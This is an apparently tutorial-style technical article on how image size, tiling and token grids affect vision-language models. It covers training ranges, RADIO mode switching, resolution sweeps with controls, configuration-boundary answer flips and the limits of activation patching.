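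The token grid also affects how well the language model uses what the encoder preserves. In another of the team's tests, strips ten tokens wide contained between 6 and 20 objects. A linear classifier trained on the final visual tokens recovered every count. The language model's accuracy was 93.3 to 100 percent with fewer than ten objects, 26.7 percent with exactly ten and zero with more. The AllSpark Team attribute the drop to crowding, which enlarging the image would relieve. But every strip was ten tokens wide, so crowding always increased with the number of objects, and the model may have been poor at counting past ten. Testing the same count at several spacings would separate the two explanations.

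More visual tokens also compete for attention, which assigns each token a share in proportion to $e^z$, where $z$ is its score. The shares add up to one. Suppose one text token scores 6 points higher than every image token, and the $N$ image tokens all have the same score. Ignoring the rest of the text, the text token's share is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + N}$$

This gives the text token a share of 0.41 with 576 image tokens and 0.28 with 1,024, a drop of almost a third even though its score is unchanged. Keeping the share at 0.41 would require an advantage of about 6.58.

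An object in the image doesn't lose out in this way if its patches grow in proportion to the total. Suppose it covers 36 of 576 patches at 336 pixels and 64 of 1,024 at 448, and each of its patches scores 2 points above the background. Among the image tokens alone, its share is 0.33 at both sizes:

$$\frac{36e^2}{36e^2 + 540} = \frac{64e^2}{64e^2 + 960} \approx 0.33$$

A full stop that fits into one patch at either size loses attention share, just as the text token does. Real attention scores are uneven and can change with the resize, so the example suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't predict what happens in LLaVA-1.5.

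### How to establish the training range

Whether these changes put a model off-distribution depends on the range of resolutions it was trained on. That range is easy to establish for LLaVA-1.5 because it uses a single grid, but other models need more investigation.

A model's technical report and training configuration usually give the limits of its training inputs, which may differ between components. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of InternVL 1.5, a predecessor of InternVL 2.5. Its encoder was trained first at 224 pixels, then at 448, and then on images split into one to twelve 448-pixel tiles. Twelve tiles plus a thumbnail of the whole image come to 3,328 visual tokens, and training sequences were limited to 4,096 tokens, including text. An image with 20 tiles would therefore be off-distribution for the language model in both tile count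 and sequence length, but each tile would still have a shape the encoder was trained on.

A published tile limit may cover several images. Chen and colleagues packed multiple samples into each training sequence for InternVL 2.5 to save computation, and the limit of 48 tiles applies to the whole sequence. Tokens from one sample couldn't attend to those from another. Individual datasets had lower limits of 24 or 36 tiles for high-resolution documents, infographics and sets of several images, 6 or 12 for most other images, and 1 for each video frame. Twelve tiles is therefore well within the training range for documents and at the top of it for many photographs.

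Some configurations within the limit may never occur in training. Because InternVL 1.5 also matches the grid to the image's proportions, a square image always gets a square grid, which has one, four or nine tiles when the limit is twelve. A square image with six tiles would be new to the model, even though six is a common count for other shapes. The most reliable way to find such gaps is to run the training images through the preprocessing software and count the configurations. If the training data aren't public, an experimenter knows the limits but not how often each size occurred, and can't infer this from the released software because it may accept sizes that were absent from training.

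The range of resolutions used in training affects how to interpret a drop in score. Outside that range, unfamiliar positions, token counts or layouts could lower the score even when the image contains more detail. Within it, an unfamiliar size is a less likely cause, and lost detail is a more likely one if the test image is smaller.

### InternVL 1.5 beyond its training range

Chen and colleagues tested InternVL 1.5 with up to 40 tiles, more than three times the number used in training. Forty tiles and a thumbnail make 10,496 visual tokens, over two and a half times the length of a training sequence. The model still worked, and the effect of adding tiles depended on the task. The table shows the direction of change with more tiles. It also gives the score that Chen and colleagues use to compare InternVL 1.5 with other models, which indicates the model's general level, not the size of the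 change.

| Benchmark | Task | Comparison score | With more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Questions about documents | 90.9 | Gain |
| InfoVQA | Questions about infographics | 72.5 | Gain |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 80.6 | Gain |
| OCRBench | Mixed text reading, out of 1,000 | 724 | Gain |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 80.7 | Slight decline |
| MMMU | Problems from many academic subjects | 45.2 | Slight decline |
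| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on mixed skills | 82.2 | Slight decline |
| HallusionBench | Resistance to visual illusions and false claims | 49.3 | Slight decline |

The MMMU tests stopped at 18 tiles because questions with several images used too much memory at higher tile counts.

Chen and colleagues describe the model as robust to changes in resolution, and it did keep working beyond its training range. But the results don't show that the extra tiles were harmless. On reading tasks, the benefit of larger letters may have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar tile counts, while tasks that gain little from detail may have shown only the harm. Comparing these results with those of a model trained on up to 40 tiles would help separate the two effects.

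Raising the tile limit can also change how the model receives small images. In training, a picture of 800 by 1,300 pixels became a grid two tiles wide and three high, or 896 by 1,344 pixels. If the same rule can choose from all grids of up to 40 tiles, the grid closest to the picture's proportions is five wide and eight high. The software would then enlarge the picture to 2,240 by 3,584 pixels and produce all 40 tiles without adding detail, so a test at 40 tiles partly measures the effect of enlargement.

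### Mode switching in the RADIO encoders

A size within the training range can still cause trouble if training taught the model to treat that size differently. RADIO, a family of image encoders from NVIDIA, is a clear example. NVIDIA trains each encoder by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of existing "teacher" networks. The teachers for early versions included CLIP; DINOv2, whose features capture objects and depth; and SAM, which outlines objects.

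*AM-RADIO* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first model and said that it could "process any resolution and aspect ratio". A year later, Heinrich and colleagues found that its accuracy at classifying photographs dropped sharply above about 512 pixels. They also turned its features into colour maps, which resembled those from DINOv2 up to 512 pixels. At higher resolutions, the maps resembled those from SAM, with sharp outlines, flat interiors and the artefacts that SAM produces by processing an image in windows.

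The training procedure explains the change. Heinrich and colleagues studied this by training a smaller version of the original model in the same way. This student model learned from CLIP and DINOv2 on 432-pixel images and from SAM on 1,024-pixel images, so it was never trained to produce CLIP-like or DINOv2-like features at 1,024 pixels. It could reduce its training loss by producing one kind of feature for small images and another for large ones, which the researchers call mode switching. On their measure of variance across image sizes, this time with finer steps between sizes, the student scored 0.357, compared with 0.126 for DINOv2.

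Another student, trained with all the teachers at low resolution only, didn't switch modes, but its quality still fell quickly on large images. It had no training at 1,024 pixels, while the student that switched modes had trained at that size for a different job. A list of training sizes would have revealed only the low-resolution student's problem.

To fix this, the researchers had the student learn from every teacher at both 432 and 1,024 pixels in the last stage of training. CLIP has a fixed input size, so they gave it the image at that size and shrank the student's larger feature map to match. For SAM, which needs large inputs, they combined several small images into a mosaic and separated the features afterwards. The variance of the resulting model, RADIOv2.5-L, fell to 0.102.

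When Heinrich and colleagues changed only the encoder's resolution training, its classification accuracy rose from 78.35 to 81.21 percent. In a VLM that used the encoder, the TextVQA score rose from 57.01 to 59.44 and the DocVQA score from 24.19 to 33.99. One measure of depth estimation fell slightly, from 82.63 to 82.39.

Mode switching may also carry over into a VLM. Heinrich and colleagues built VLMs with the older encoder at 512 and 768 pixels. At the higher resolution, the average score over eleven benchmarks fell from 58.76 to 56.66, and the AI2D score fell from 78.9 to 73.4. The researchers compressed the encoder's output to 196 tokens at both resolutions, so a larger number of visual tokens can't explain the drop.

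In C-RADIOv4, a later version, Ranzinger and colleagues replaced the two training sizes with ten, from 128 to 1,152 pixels. The encoder also worked above that range. Its score on ADE20k, a benchmark for labeling every pixel in an image, rose from 57.02 at 1,024 pixels to 57.72 at 1,536. The test used a linear probe, a small readout trained on the encoder's features, so it shows that the features remained useful at that size. A finished VLM has no such readout to help its language model adapt.

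Raising the resolution can also improve an encoder's results on one task and worsen them on another. Ranzinger and colleagues report that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, labels pixels better at higher resolutions. But when they classified whole images by finding similar ones, its accuracy peaked at around 192 to 256 pixels. An experimenter can use a model's training range to predict where problems are likely, but still needs to test each task.

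### When size and content go together

The tile limits in InternVL 2.5 link image size to content. During training, an A4 page from a document dataset with a limit of 36 tiles gets a grid five wide and seven high, the closest match to the page's proportions. If an experimenter then tests the model with a limit of 12 tiles for every image, the page gets only six, while a 4:3 photograph gets 12. Six tiles is well within the model's training range, but A4 pages from that dataset never had so few during training.

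This suggests that a VLM may learn to process images differently depending on their tile count, because images with many tiles were often documents in training. A photograph with 35 tiles, or a page with six, would then be unusual even though both tile counts were common in training. Chen and colleagues report the limits but don't test for this effect.

RADIO makes the idea plausible, since its student learned to associate image size with a particular kind of output. But the comparison with InternVL is loose, because RADIO's training rewarded different features at different sizes, on images from the same dataset. InternVL's training rewards the correct answer at every size, which puts less pressure on the model to develop separate modes.

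One way to test the hypothesis would be to train two models on the same data, setting tile limits by content for one and assigning the same limits to images at random for the other. The experimenter would then test both models on photographs and documents at matched tile counts. If only the first model did worse on unusual combinations, such as photographs with 35 tiles, the link between size and content in training would be the likely cause.

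## Test a fixed model at another resolution with controls

Comparing a model's scores at two image sizes at inference gives too little evidence for a specific claim about its weights. The experimenter first records what preprocessing did to each image, then runs the model at sizes inside and outside its training range, and finally repeats the comparison with images altered one factor at a time.

### Record what the model receives

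An image file's size is a poor guide to what reaches the model. Kimhi, Shabtay and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, a paper on choosing the image size to suit the question, give approximate formulas for the number of visual tokens $V$. The first is for Qwen2.5-VL with an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, and the second is for a tiling model like LLaVA-NeXT with a square image of side $s$:

$$V = \left\lceil \frac{H}{28} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{W}{28} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad V = 576\left(1 + \min\left(\left\lceil \frac{s}{336} \right\rceil^2, 4\right)\right)$$

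Enlarging a square image from 1,024 to 4,096 pixels takes Qwen2.5-VL from 1,369 tokens to 21,609. The tiling model stays at 2,880.

With an open model, the experimenter can run the released preprocessing on every test image and save the internal image size, tile grid and token grid. A formula may miss other settings, such as the router in InternVL3.5's Flash variants that picks a compression rate for each image. Zhao and colleagues tested the standard versions, which lack this router. The experimenter can also fix the configuration in advance. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) restricts InternVL3.5 to a single view, which gives 256 tokens for every image.

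Commercial services also do their own resizing. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, collected the rules for Claude, Gemini, OpenAI and Qwen models and checked them against the token counts that the services reported. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches recent Claude models at 2,212 by 1,659. OpenAI's default setting keeps the full size but rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7 percent on 601 questions about small details in large photos, but that score counts as wrong the 215 questions for which the service rejected the photo. The model scored 79.0 percent on the other 386, so the difference between the two scores comes from the upload limit rather than the model's vision.

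The token count alone also may not show the size at which a model processes an image. At its high setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash turns any image with 4:3 proportions into a grid of 38 by 28 tokens. Vohra and Xu printed random codes on blank canvases of several sizes and found the smallest letters that each model read half the time. For Flash, these letters were 0.15 of a token tall on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide and 0.06 of a token tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. Each token therefore carried more detail on the larger canvas, which suggests that the internal image size had grown while the token count stayed the same.

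The same codes can be used to check the effect of a documented resize. On the two largest canvases, Claude's current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as an older limit, so letters should have to be 1.74 times taller under the older one. On the 8,000-pixel canvas, the measured height ratio was close to the expected 1.74, at 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 4,096-pixel canvas, it was about 1.55 for both models, below the expected value.

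### Sweep across the training range

A sweep should include several sizes on each side of the model's training limit, with extra points near any size where the configuration changes. For InternVL 2.5, this means testing several tile counts up to the training limit for the type of image being tested and several above it. LLaVA-1.5 was trained with a single grid, so a sweep within its training range can vary only the detail in the image file.

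In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at a range of image resolutions. They took questions from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only those with images larger than 1,344 pixels on both sides. They discarded questions that both GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5-72B could answer without the image, and human reviewers checked the rest. This left 1,200 questions, 200 for each of six skills. Li and colleagues then resized every image to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer edge, making 14,400 test items.

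They report average accuracy and three measures of stability. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the sizes with the order of the scores, and equals 1 if accuracy rises at every step. Absolute continuous error (ACE) adds up the changes between neighbouring sizes, whatever their direction:

$$\text{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} |\text{Acc}_{i+1} - \text{Acc}_i|$$

Relative continuous error is ACE divided by average accuracy. Li and colleagues treat a high ACE as a lack of robustness, and Qwen2.5-VL did worst by that measure. But ACE also counts steady improvement as error. When a model's accuracy ends higher than it began, its ACE equals the net gain plus twice the sum of its drops. The last two columns of this table separate the net gain from the drops.

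| Model | Accuracy at 112 px | At 448 px | At 1,344 px | ACE | Net gain | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.362 | 0.532 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.031 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.363 | 0.503 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.420 | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.013 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.403 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o | 0.423 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.007 |
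| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.019 |

MiniCPM-o lost no accuracy at any step, yet its ACE is higher than GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-VL has the largest drops, but they total only 3.1 points over eleven steps. mPLUG-Owl3 has the lowest ACE, but it has no dynamic resolution for single images and gained little from larger images. Li and colleagues doubt that its low ACE reflects real robustness.

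The average also hides large differences between skills. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each skill. From 112 to 1,344 pixels, the line rises by about 2 points for questions about the general content of a picture and by about 46 for reading text, although the actual text-reading scores climb steeply at first and then level off. Every model was tested at the same twelve sizes, so one size may be within one model's training range and outside another's.

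Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average score. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, padded and enlarged images and tracked how ten open models' answers to 1,000 questions changed. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision got about half the questions wrong on the original images, but only 11.4 percent wrong under every condition. Schild and de Melo infer that many of its errors came from how the model processed the image, not from an inability to reason. Some of the corrected answers could be luck, since each new version of an image gives the model another chance to guess.

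They address the averaging by reporting both the share of initially correct answers that stay correct and the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Both figures need a baseline for random variation. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their printed codes a second time, between 84 and 100 percent of the repeated readings matched the first. Unless a model's output is deterministic, an experimenter should run some identical images twice and subtract the rate at which the answers change.

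### Change one factor at a time

Suppose a model with dynamic resolution, 14-pixel patches and a 2×2 merge reads the notice board at 1,344 pixels but not at 672. Two altered versions of the 672-pixel image help explain why: one placed on a blank 1,344-pixel canvas, and one enlarged to 1,344 pixels.

| Test image | Letter height | Detail | Visual tokens | Tokens that cover the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
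| 672-pixel version | 12 px | Reduced | 576 | 576 |
| The same, padded to 1,344 | 12 px | Reduced | 2,304 | 576 |
| The same, enlarged to 1,344 | 24 px | Reduced | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Original at 1,344 | 24 px | Full | 2,304 | 2,304 |

From the first row to the second, the image gains blank tokens. From the second to the third, the notice grows within the token grid. From the third to the last, the fine detail returns. The effect of the plain resize is the sum of the three steps:

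$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{small}} = (A_{\text{pad}} - A_{\text{small}}) + (A_{\text{enlarged}} - A_{\text{pad}}) + (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{enlarged}})$$

Li and colleagues ran all the necessary conditions on a model whose baseline scores match Qwen2.5-VL's. They enlarged the images with DiffIR, a network that also sharpens them. Their results, arranged in this order, divide the gain from resolution as follows.

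| Step | 224 to 448 px | 448 to 896 px | 224 to 896 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the smaller size | 0.445 | 0.532 | 0.445 |
| Add blank padding | +0.003 | +0.021 | −0.007 |
| Enlarge the picture instead | +0.025 | +0.005 | +0.040 |
| Restore the real detail | +0.059 | +0.040 | +0.120 |
| Accuracy at the larger size | 0.532 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Real detail accounts for 61 to 78 percent of the gain, and extra tokens alone add little. DiffIR estimates missing detail, so the second step includes the effect of that estimated detail as well as the enlargement. Plain bicubic interpolation, which computes new pixels only from nearby existing ones, would be a cleaner control.

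Among the other sizes, padding a 224-pixel image to 672 pixels raised accuracy the most, by 0.008, or about ten questions out of 1,200. Padding to 1,344 pixels lowered accuracy by 0.005 for the 224-pixel images and 0.007 for the 448-pixel ones. Li and colleagues suggest that some extra visual tokens make the model rely more on the image, while too many dilute its attention. Accuracy scores can't confirm either explanation, and differences this small may be due to chance.

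**Downscaling an image and then upscaling it to its original size** is the control for detail. It removes fine detail while keeping the image dimensions and token grid the same, but the resulting blur may be unlike the images the model was trained on. This matters less for a model like PaliGemma, whose training included upscaled images. For other models, the experimenter can add questions that don't depend on fine detail, such as whether the picture shows a notice board or a dog. If scores on those questions also fall, the blur is probably affecting the model's answers in some way besides removing detail.

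**Padding** controls for token count only if preprocessing doesn't shrink the padded image. LLaVA-1.5 would reduce a notice board on a 2,688-pixel canvas to its usual 336-pixel square. The letters would lose detail, shrinking from 6 pixels to 3, and the token count would stay at 576. Hosted models and models with a token limit have the same problem on large canvases.

Even in a suitable model, padding changes the picture's position and its share of the whole image. All ten models Schild and de Melo tested kept more of their correct answers with the picture in the centre than in the top-left corner, even though the corner preserves the original patch borders and the centre may not. Averaged over several canvas sizes, LLaVA-1.5 kept 67 percent in the centre and 59 percent in the corner. An experimenter should therefore try several positions before attributing lost answers to the extra tokens.

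The shape of the padded image also matters. Schild and de Melo compared padding in one direction, which makes a long thin image, with padding in both. Pixtral, an open VLM, kept 52 percent of its correct answers on the thin images and 71 percent on the larger ones, even though the thin images produced fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the number of tokens was not the main cause of the lost accuracy. Schild and de Melo attribute the loss to position encodings, although a thin image also changes the tile layout in models that use tiles.

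To check whether white borders are off-distribution, they also painted the irrelevant parts of photographs white. All the models they tested improved. But the paint also removed distractions, and that benefit could have hidden some harm from the white areas.

**Enlarging without new detail** tests whether the size of an object in the token grid matters. The effect varies between models. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 68 percent of its correct answers under enlargement and 87 percent under centred padding, while Pixtral kept 89 percent under enlargement and 71 percent under padding. Vohra and Xu found that a larger presentation could help even when Claude already received the photo at full size. On 304 such questions, cutting the photo into as many as nine overlapping tiles, sent with an overview, raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

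Size can also affect an answer in ways unrelated to legibility. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) rescales pictures of single objects and asks 12 models for numerical estimates. Enlarging the object by a factor of 1.4 left the median estimate unchanged, but shrinking it to 0.6 of its size lowered five models' accuracy by 2.6 to 6.1 points. Most of these five didn't consistently give lower estimates, so they weren't basing their answers only on the object's size in the picture.

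### Switch the configuration and keep the image

The controls so far change the image and let the preprocessing adjust to it. Another control keeps the image the same and changes the preprocessing. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* at configuration boundaries, the image sizes at which one more pixel changes the tiling or token grid. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height switched MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four tiles to two and changed its answer from correct to wrong.

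They began with pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. In a crossing pair, the two images had different configurations. In a control pair, made from the same source image at a nearby size, both had the same one. For each kind of pair, the correctness-flip rate is the share in which the model answered one image correctly and the other wrongly:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i^{(1)} - s_i^{(2)}|, \qquad \Delta = \text{CFR}_{\text{cross}} - \text{CFR}_{\text{control}}$$

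$s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The control pairs account for flips that any one-pixel resize would cause, and $\Delta$ is the excess at the boundary. This table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points for seven models on four benchmarks. ChartQA contains questions about charts.

| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | DocVQA | ChartQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.37 | 4.69 | 6.25 | 2.73 | 3.76 |
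| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.12 | 4.30 | 7.81 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.91 | 6.84 | 6.25 | 5.08 | 5.52 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.26 | 10.87 | 16.67 | 9.09 | 10.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.52 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 3.52 | 5.27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.21 | 8.70 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.47 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 7.42 | 5.18 |

The mean excess is 5.59 points, and 27 of the 28 values are positive. For 19 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero, without correction for the number of tests. The InternVL figures are much less certain because they are based on only 95 pairs for VQAv2, 46 for TextVQA, 30 for DocVQA and 22 for ChartQA, compared with 256 or 512 pairs per benchmark for the other models. InternVL3's excess of 9.09 points on ChartQA amounts to two pairs. Without the two InternVL models, the mean excess is 4.92 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

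A crossing pair still changes the image as well as the configuration. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues ran both images in each crossing pair under both configurations, using one model from each of four families. This let them vary the image or the configuration while holding the other fixed. Switching the configuration caused 3.56 to 7.93 points more flips than switching the image.

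That test compares a complete change of tiling or token grid with a one-pixel resize. Halving an image would remove far more detail than a one-pixel change, so the result doesn't imply that configuration matters more than resolution in general. Switching the configuration can also change the token count, positions, tile borders and how much detail survives preprocessing. The test shows that these changes together affect correctness, but not which of them is responsible.

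Lin and colleagues also gave both images in a pair the same configuration, either the one with fewer tokens or tiles (Low) or the one with more (High). The table shows the change from normal processing, in points for disagreements and accuracy and in percent for tokens.

| Model | Shared configuration | Disagreements | Accuracy | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Low | −3.32 | −0.34 | −3.4 |
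| | High | −4.05 | −0.02 | +3.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Low | −4.83 | −2.66 | −37.6 |
| | High | −7.03 | +3.03 | +37.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Low | −6.49 | −2.37 | −24.0 |
| | High | −6.74 | +2.00 | +24.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | Low | −9.03 | −0.43 | −44.2 |
| | High | −7.38 | +0.70 | +44.2 |

A shared configuration made answers more consistent in every case, but not always more accurate. Fixing the configuration in a resolution study can therefore remove noise, but the model is then tested under settings its users may not get.

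### Wrong answers about readable text

A flip at a boundary might mean that the model could no longer see the relevant text. Lin and colleagues tested this on 300 errors that a different configuration could correct on the same image. They kept the visual tokens that had produced the wrong answer and prompted the model to read the image. Where necessary, the prompt described the relevant text or gave its location, but it did not supply the answer. The model transcribed the target completely in 178 cases, or 59.3 percent.

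The model had enough information in those cases but still answered the original question incorrectly. The percentage applies to a selected group of errors, since Lin and colleagues had already excluded those that the other configuration couldn't fix. The figure might be very different for errors caused by a hard question or an illegible photograph.

They then used attention knockout, which blocks some tokens from attending to others to test whether the output depends on that connection. In LLaVA-NeXT, they blocked text tokens from attending to the visual tokens for the target region in every layer of the language model. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of visual tokens elsewhere in the same view. The table shows how often blocking the target changed the answer or spoiled the transcription, after subtracting the effect of the control.

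| Configuration | Original question | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Gave the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

For the original question, the output depended much less on the target region under the configuration that gave the wrong answer than under the other configuration. For guided reading, it depended on that region about equally under both.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the contrast with output probabilities. For each condition, let $d$ be the drop in the average log-probability of the model's output when they blocked the target, minus the drop when they blocked other tokens. They compared the original question ($Q$) with guided reading ($R$) under the good ($G$) and bad ($B$) configurations:

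$$J = (d_{GQ} - d_{BQ}) - (d_{GR} - d_{BR})$$

A positive $J$ means that changing the configuration reduced dependence on the target more for the original question than for guided reading. $J$ was 0.451 over the full output, with a 95 percent interval from 0.260 to 0.643. For the most important part of the output, such as the first word that differed between the two answers, it was 1.596, with an interval from 0.843 to 2.411.

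Lin and colleagues conclude that changing the configuration can weaken a model's use of information that it can still read. But part of the contrast may come from the choice of cases. If a model wrongly answers with a number from elsewhere on the page, hiding the correct number is unlikely to change its answer. The knockout result therefore doesn't establish whether the model erred because it made weak use of the target or because it picked the wrong region for another reason. The result also comes from one model, and blocking attention may have its own side effects when the input is unusual.

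The final experiment tested ways to correct the 178 errors in which the target was readable. Asking the model to check its answer fixed 33. Pointing it to the right field or location fixed another 32, and having it transcribe or describe the image before answering fixed 82 more. A last group of methods used reference values or annotations to select the best parts of the model's own transcriptions, and fixed 26. Together, these methods fixed 173, or 97.2 percent of the readable cases and 57.7 percent of the original 300.

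These figures count an error as corrected if any of the methods worked, and several methods used annotations that an ordinary user wouldn't have. They also leave out correct answers that the same methods might have turned into errors. They support the claim that the models could often answer from the information in those tokens, but they don't measure the accuracy of a practical method.

### When different models need the same resolution

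An inference-time sweep usually describes one set of weights. But if unrelated models need the same resolution for the same question, that resolution probably depends partly on the question. Kimhi and colleagues provide evidence of this from the training labels for CARES, a small model that takes an image and a question and predicts the lowest sufficient resolution.

To make the labels, they ran a VLM on each image at 384, 768 and 1,024 pixels on the longer side. They scored each answer $u_k$ from 0 to 1 by how closely its spelling matched the reference. The sufficient resolution $r^*$ is the smallest one that meets two conditions:

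$$r^* = \min\{r_k : u_k \ge 0.85,\ \max_{\ell>k}(u_\ell - u_k) \le \delta\}$$

The answer must score at least 0.85, and no higher resolution may raise the score by more than a small margin $\delta$, such as 0.1. If no size qualifies, the label is 1,024. In one example, the question was who was copied in on a letter. At 384 pixels, the model's answer was "T.F. Rosel", which scored 0.7. At 768, the answer was the correct name, "T.F. Riehl", so the label was 768.

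Kimhi and colleagues compared labels from Granite-Vision-2B, a small model from IBM, with labels from Qwen3-VL-235B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. They report that the two agreed on more than 95 percent of 1,000 examples. The counts they print give a slightly lower figure:

| Qwen3-VL-235B's label | Granite: 384 | Granite: 768 | Granite: 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 328 | 6 | 3 |
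| 768 | 8 | 441 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 25 | 174 |

The two models' labels matched in 943 cases, or 94.3 percent. If they had assigned labels independently in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 37 percent. The difference suggests that much of the need for resolution comes from the image and question, for example from the size of the text that contains the answer.

The test allowed only three sizes, so two models could share a label even if one needed 400 pixels and the other 750. The 1,024 label also covers both questions that need the highest resolution and questions the model can't answer at any size. The CARES selector's choices also suited models that hadn't produced its labels, which offers some further support. InternVL3-8B kept its average score of 0.77 over nine benchmarks with 64 percent less computation on the input, and GPT-4o's average fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

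This agreement is compatible with the flips Lin and colleagues found. Two models may both need about 768 pixels to read a name, and either may still misread it when a one-pixel change alters the image's tiling.

### From a sweep to a claim about the weights

Suppose a Qwen model reads 80 percent of a set of notices correctly at 1,344 pixels and 50 percent at 672. Padding the smaller images to 1,344 pixels raises the score to 51 percent, and enlarging them to that size raises it to 55 percent. All the sizes are within the training range, repeated runs agree, and small changes in the configuration barely affect the scores. The remaining 25 points of the 30-point gap then depend on detail that the smaller files lack. If the model answers questions about the general content of the pictures equally well when the images are blurred, the experimenter can conclude that the model, with these weights,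 uses fine detail to read these notices.

If the enlarged images had scored 78 percent, the conclusion would instead be that the smaller files contained nearly all the detail the model needed, and that the model either handled small letters poorly or had too few tokens for the notice. If the scores had changed mainly with the configuration, guided reading could test whether the text was still readable from the same visual tokens.

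If a model scores lower at a resolution outside its training range, as LLaVA-1.5 does at 448 pixels, the drop supports only the claim that these weights handled that input less well.

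## Check whether internal interventions on resized images reveal the normal mechanism

To learn why LLaVA-1.5 reads worse at 448 pixels, a researcher can alter its internal activations and see how the answer changes. The most common method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. A patch can produce the expected answer through computations the model never uses on ordinary inputs, so that result does not by itself show that the copied activations are part of the model's normal mechanism.

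### How activation patching works

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to study why poor photographs lead VLMs to wrong answers. They ran each model on a clean photo and on a degraded copy, and kept the questions that it got right on the first and wrong on the second. Then they ran the degraded copy again and, at one layer, replaced the activations of a chosen set of tokens $S$ with the clean ones:

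$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{clean}} & i \in S \\ h_i^{\text{degraded}} & i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers ran as usual. This method, called denoising, puts clean activations into the degraded run to test whether they are enough to restore the answer. Noising puts degraded activations into the clean run to test whether the model needs the clean ones.

In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, restoring about 15 of the 576 tokens, in order of their estimated effect on the answer, repaired half as many errors as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took about 127 to do the same. Inside the language models, restoring all the image tokens repaired 92 to 100 percent of the errors at the first layer tested and at most 2 percent at the last. Restoring the text tokens after the image repaired 1 to 3 percent at the first layer and 99 to 100 percent at the last. In LLaVA-1.5,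 restoring the image tokens lost half its effect at about layer 10 of 32, which suggests that the text tokens already held most of the relevant information by then.

Each clean photo and its degraded copy had the same token grid, even when the copy was downsampled. The study therefore covers lost detail but not an unfamiliar grid.

### When the right answer comes by the wrong route

Patching assumes that the model could reach the patched state on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One lies at $c + (r, 0)$ and another at $c + (0, r)$. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives

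$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$$

The result is 41 percent further from the centre than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes for which this cannot happen are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The same argument applies to a VLM if we treat all the token vectors in a layer as one long vector. Each copied token may be natural, but its combination with the surrounding tokens may not be.

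They also tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap between runs. All three moved activations off their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that findings from these methods are wrong, because some divergence is harmless. If $v$ is a direction that the next weight matrix $W$ ignores, then $Wv = 0$ and

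$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

Adding $v$ makes the activation unusual but leaves the layer's output unchanged. This doesn't affect claims about the layer's output, but it could mislead someone who studies the individual weights inside $W$.

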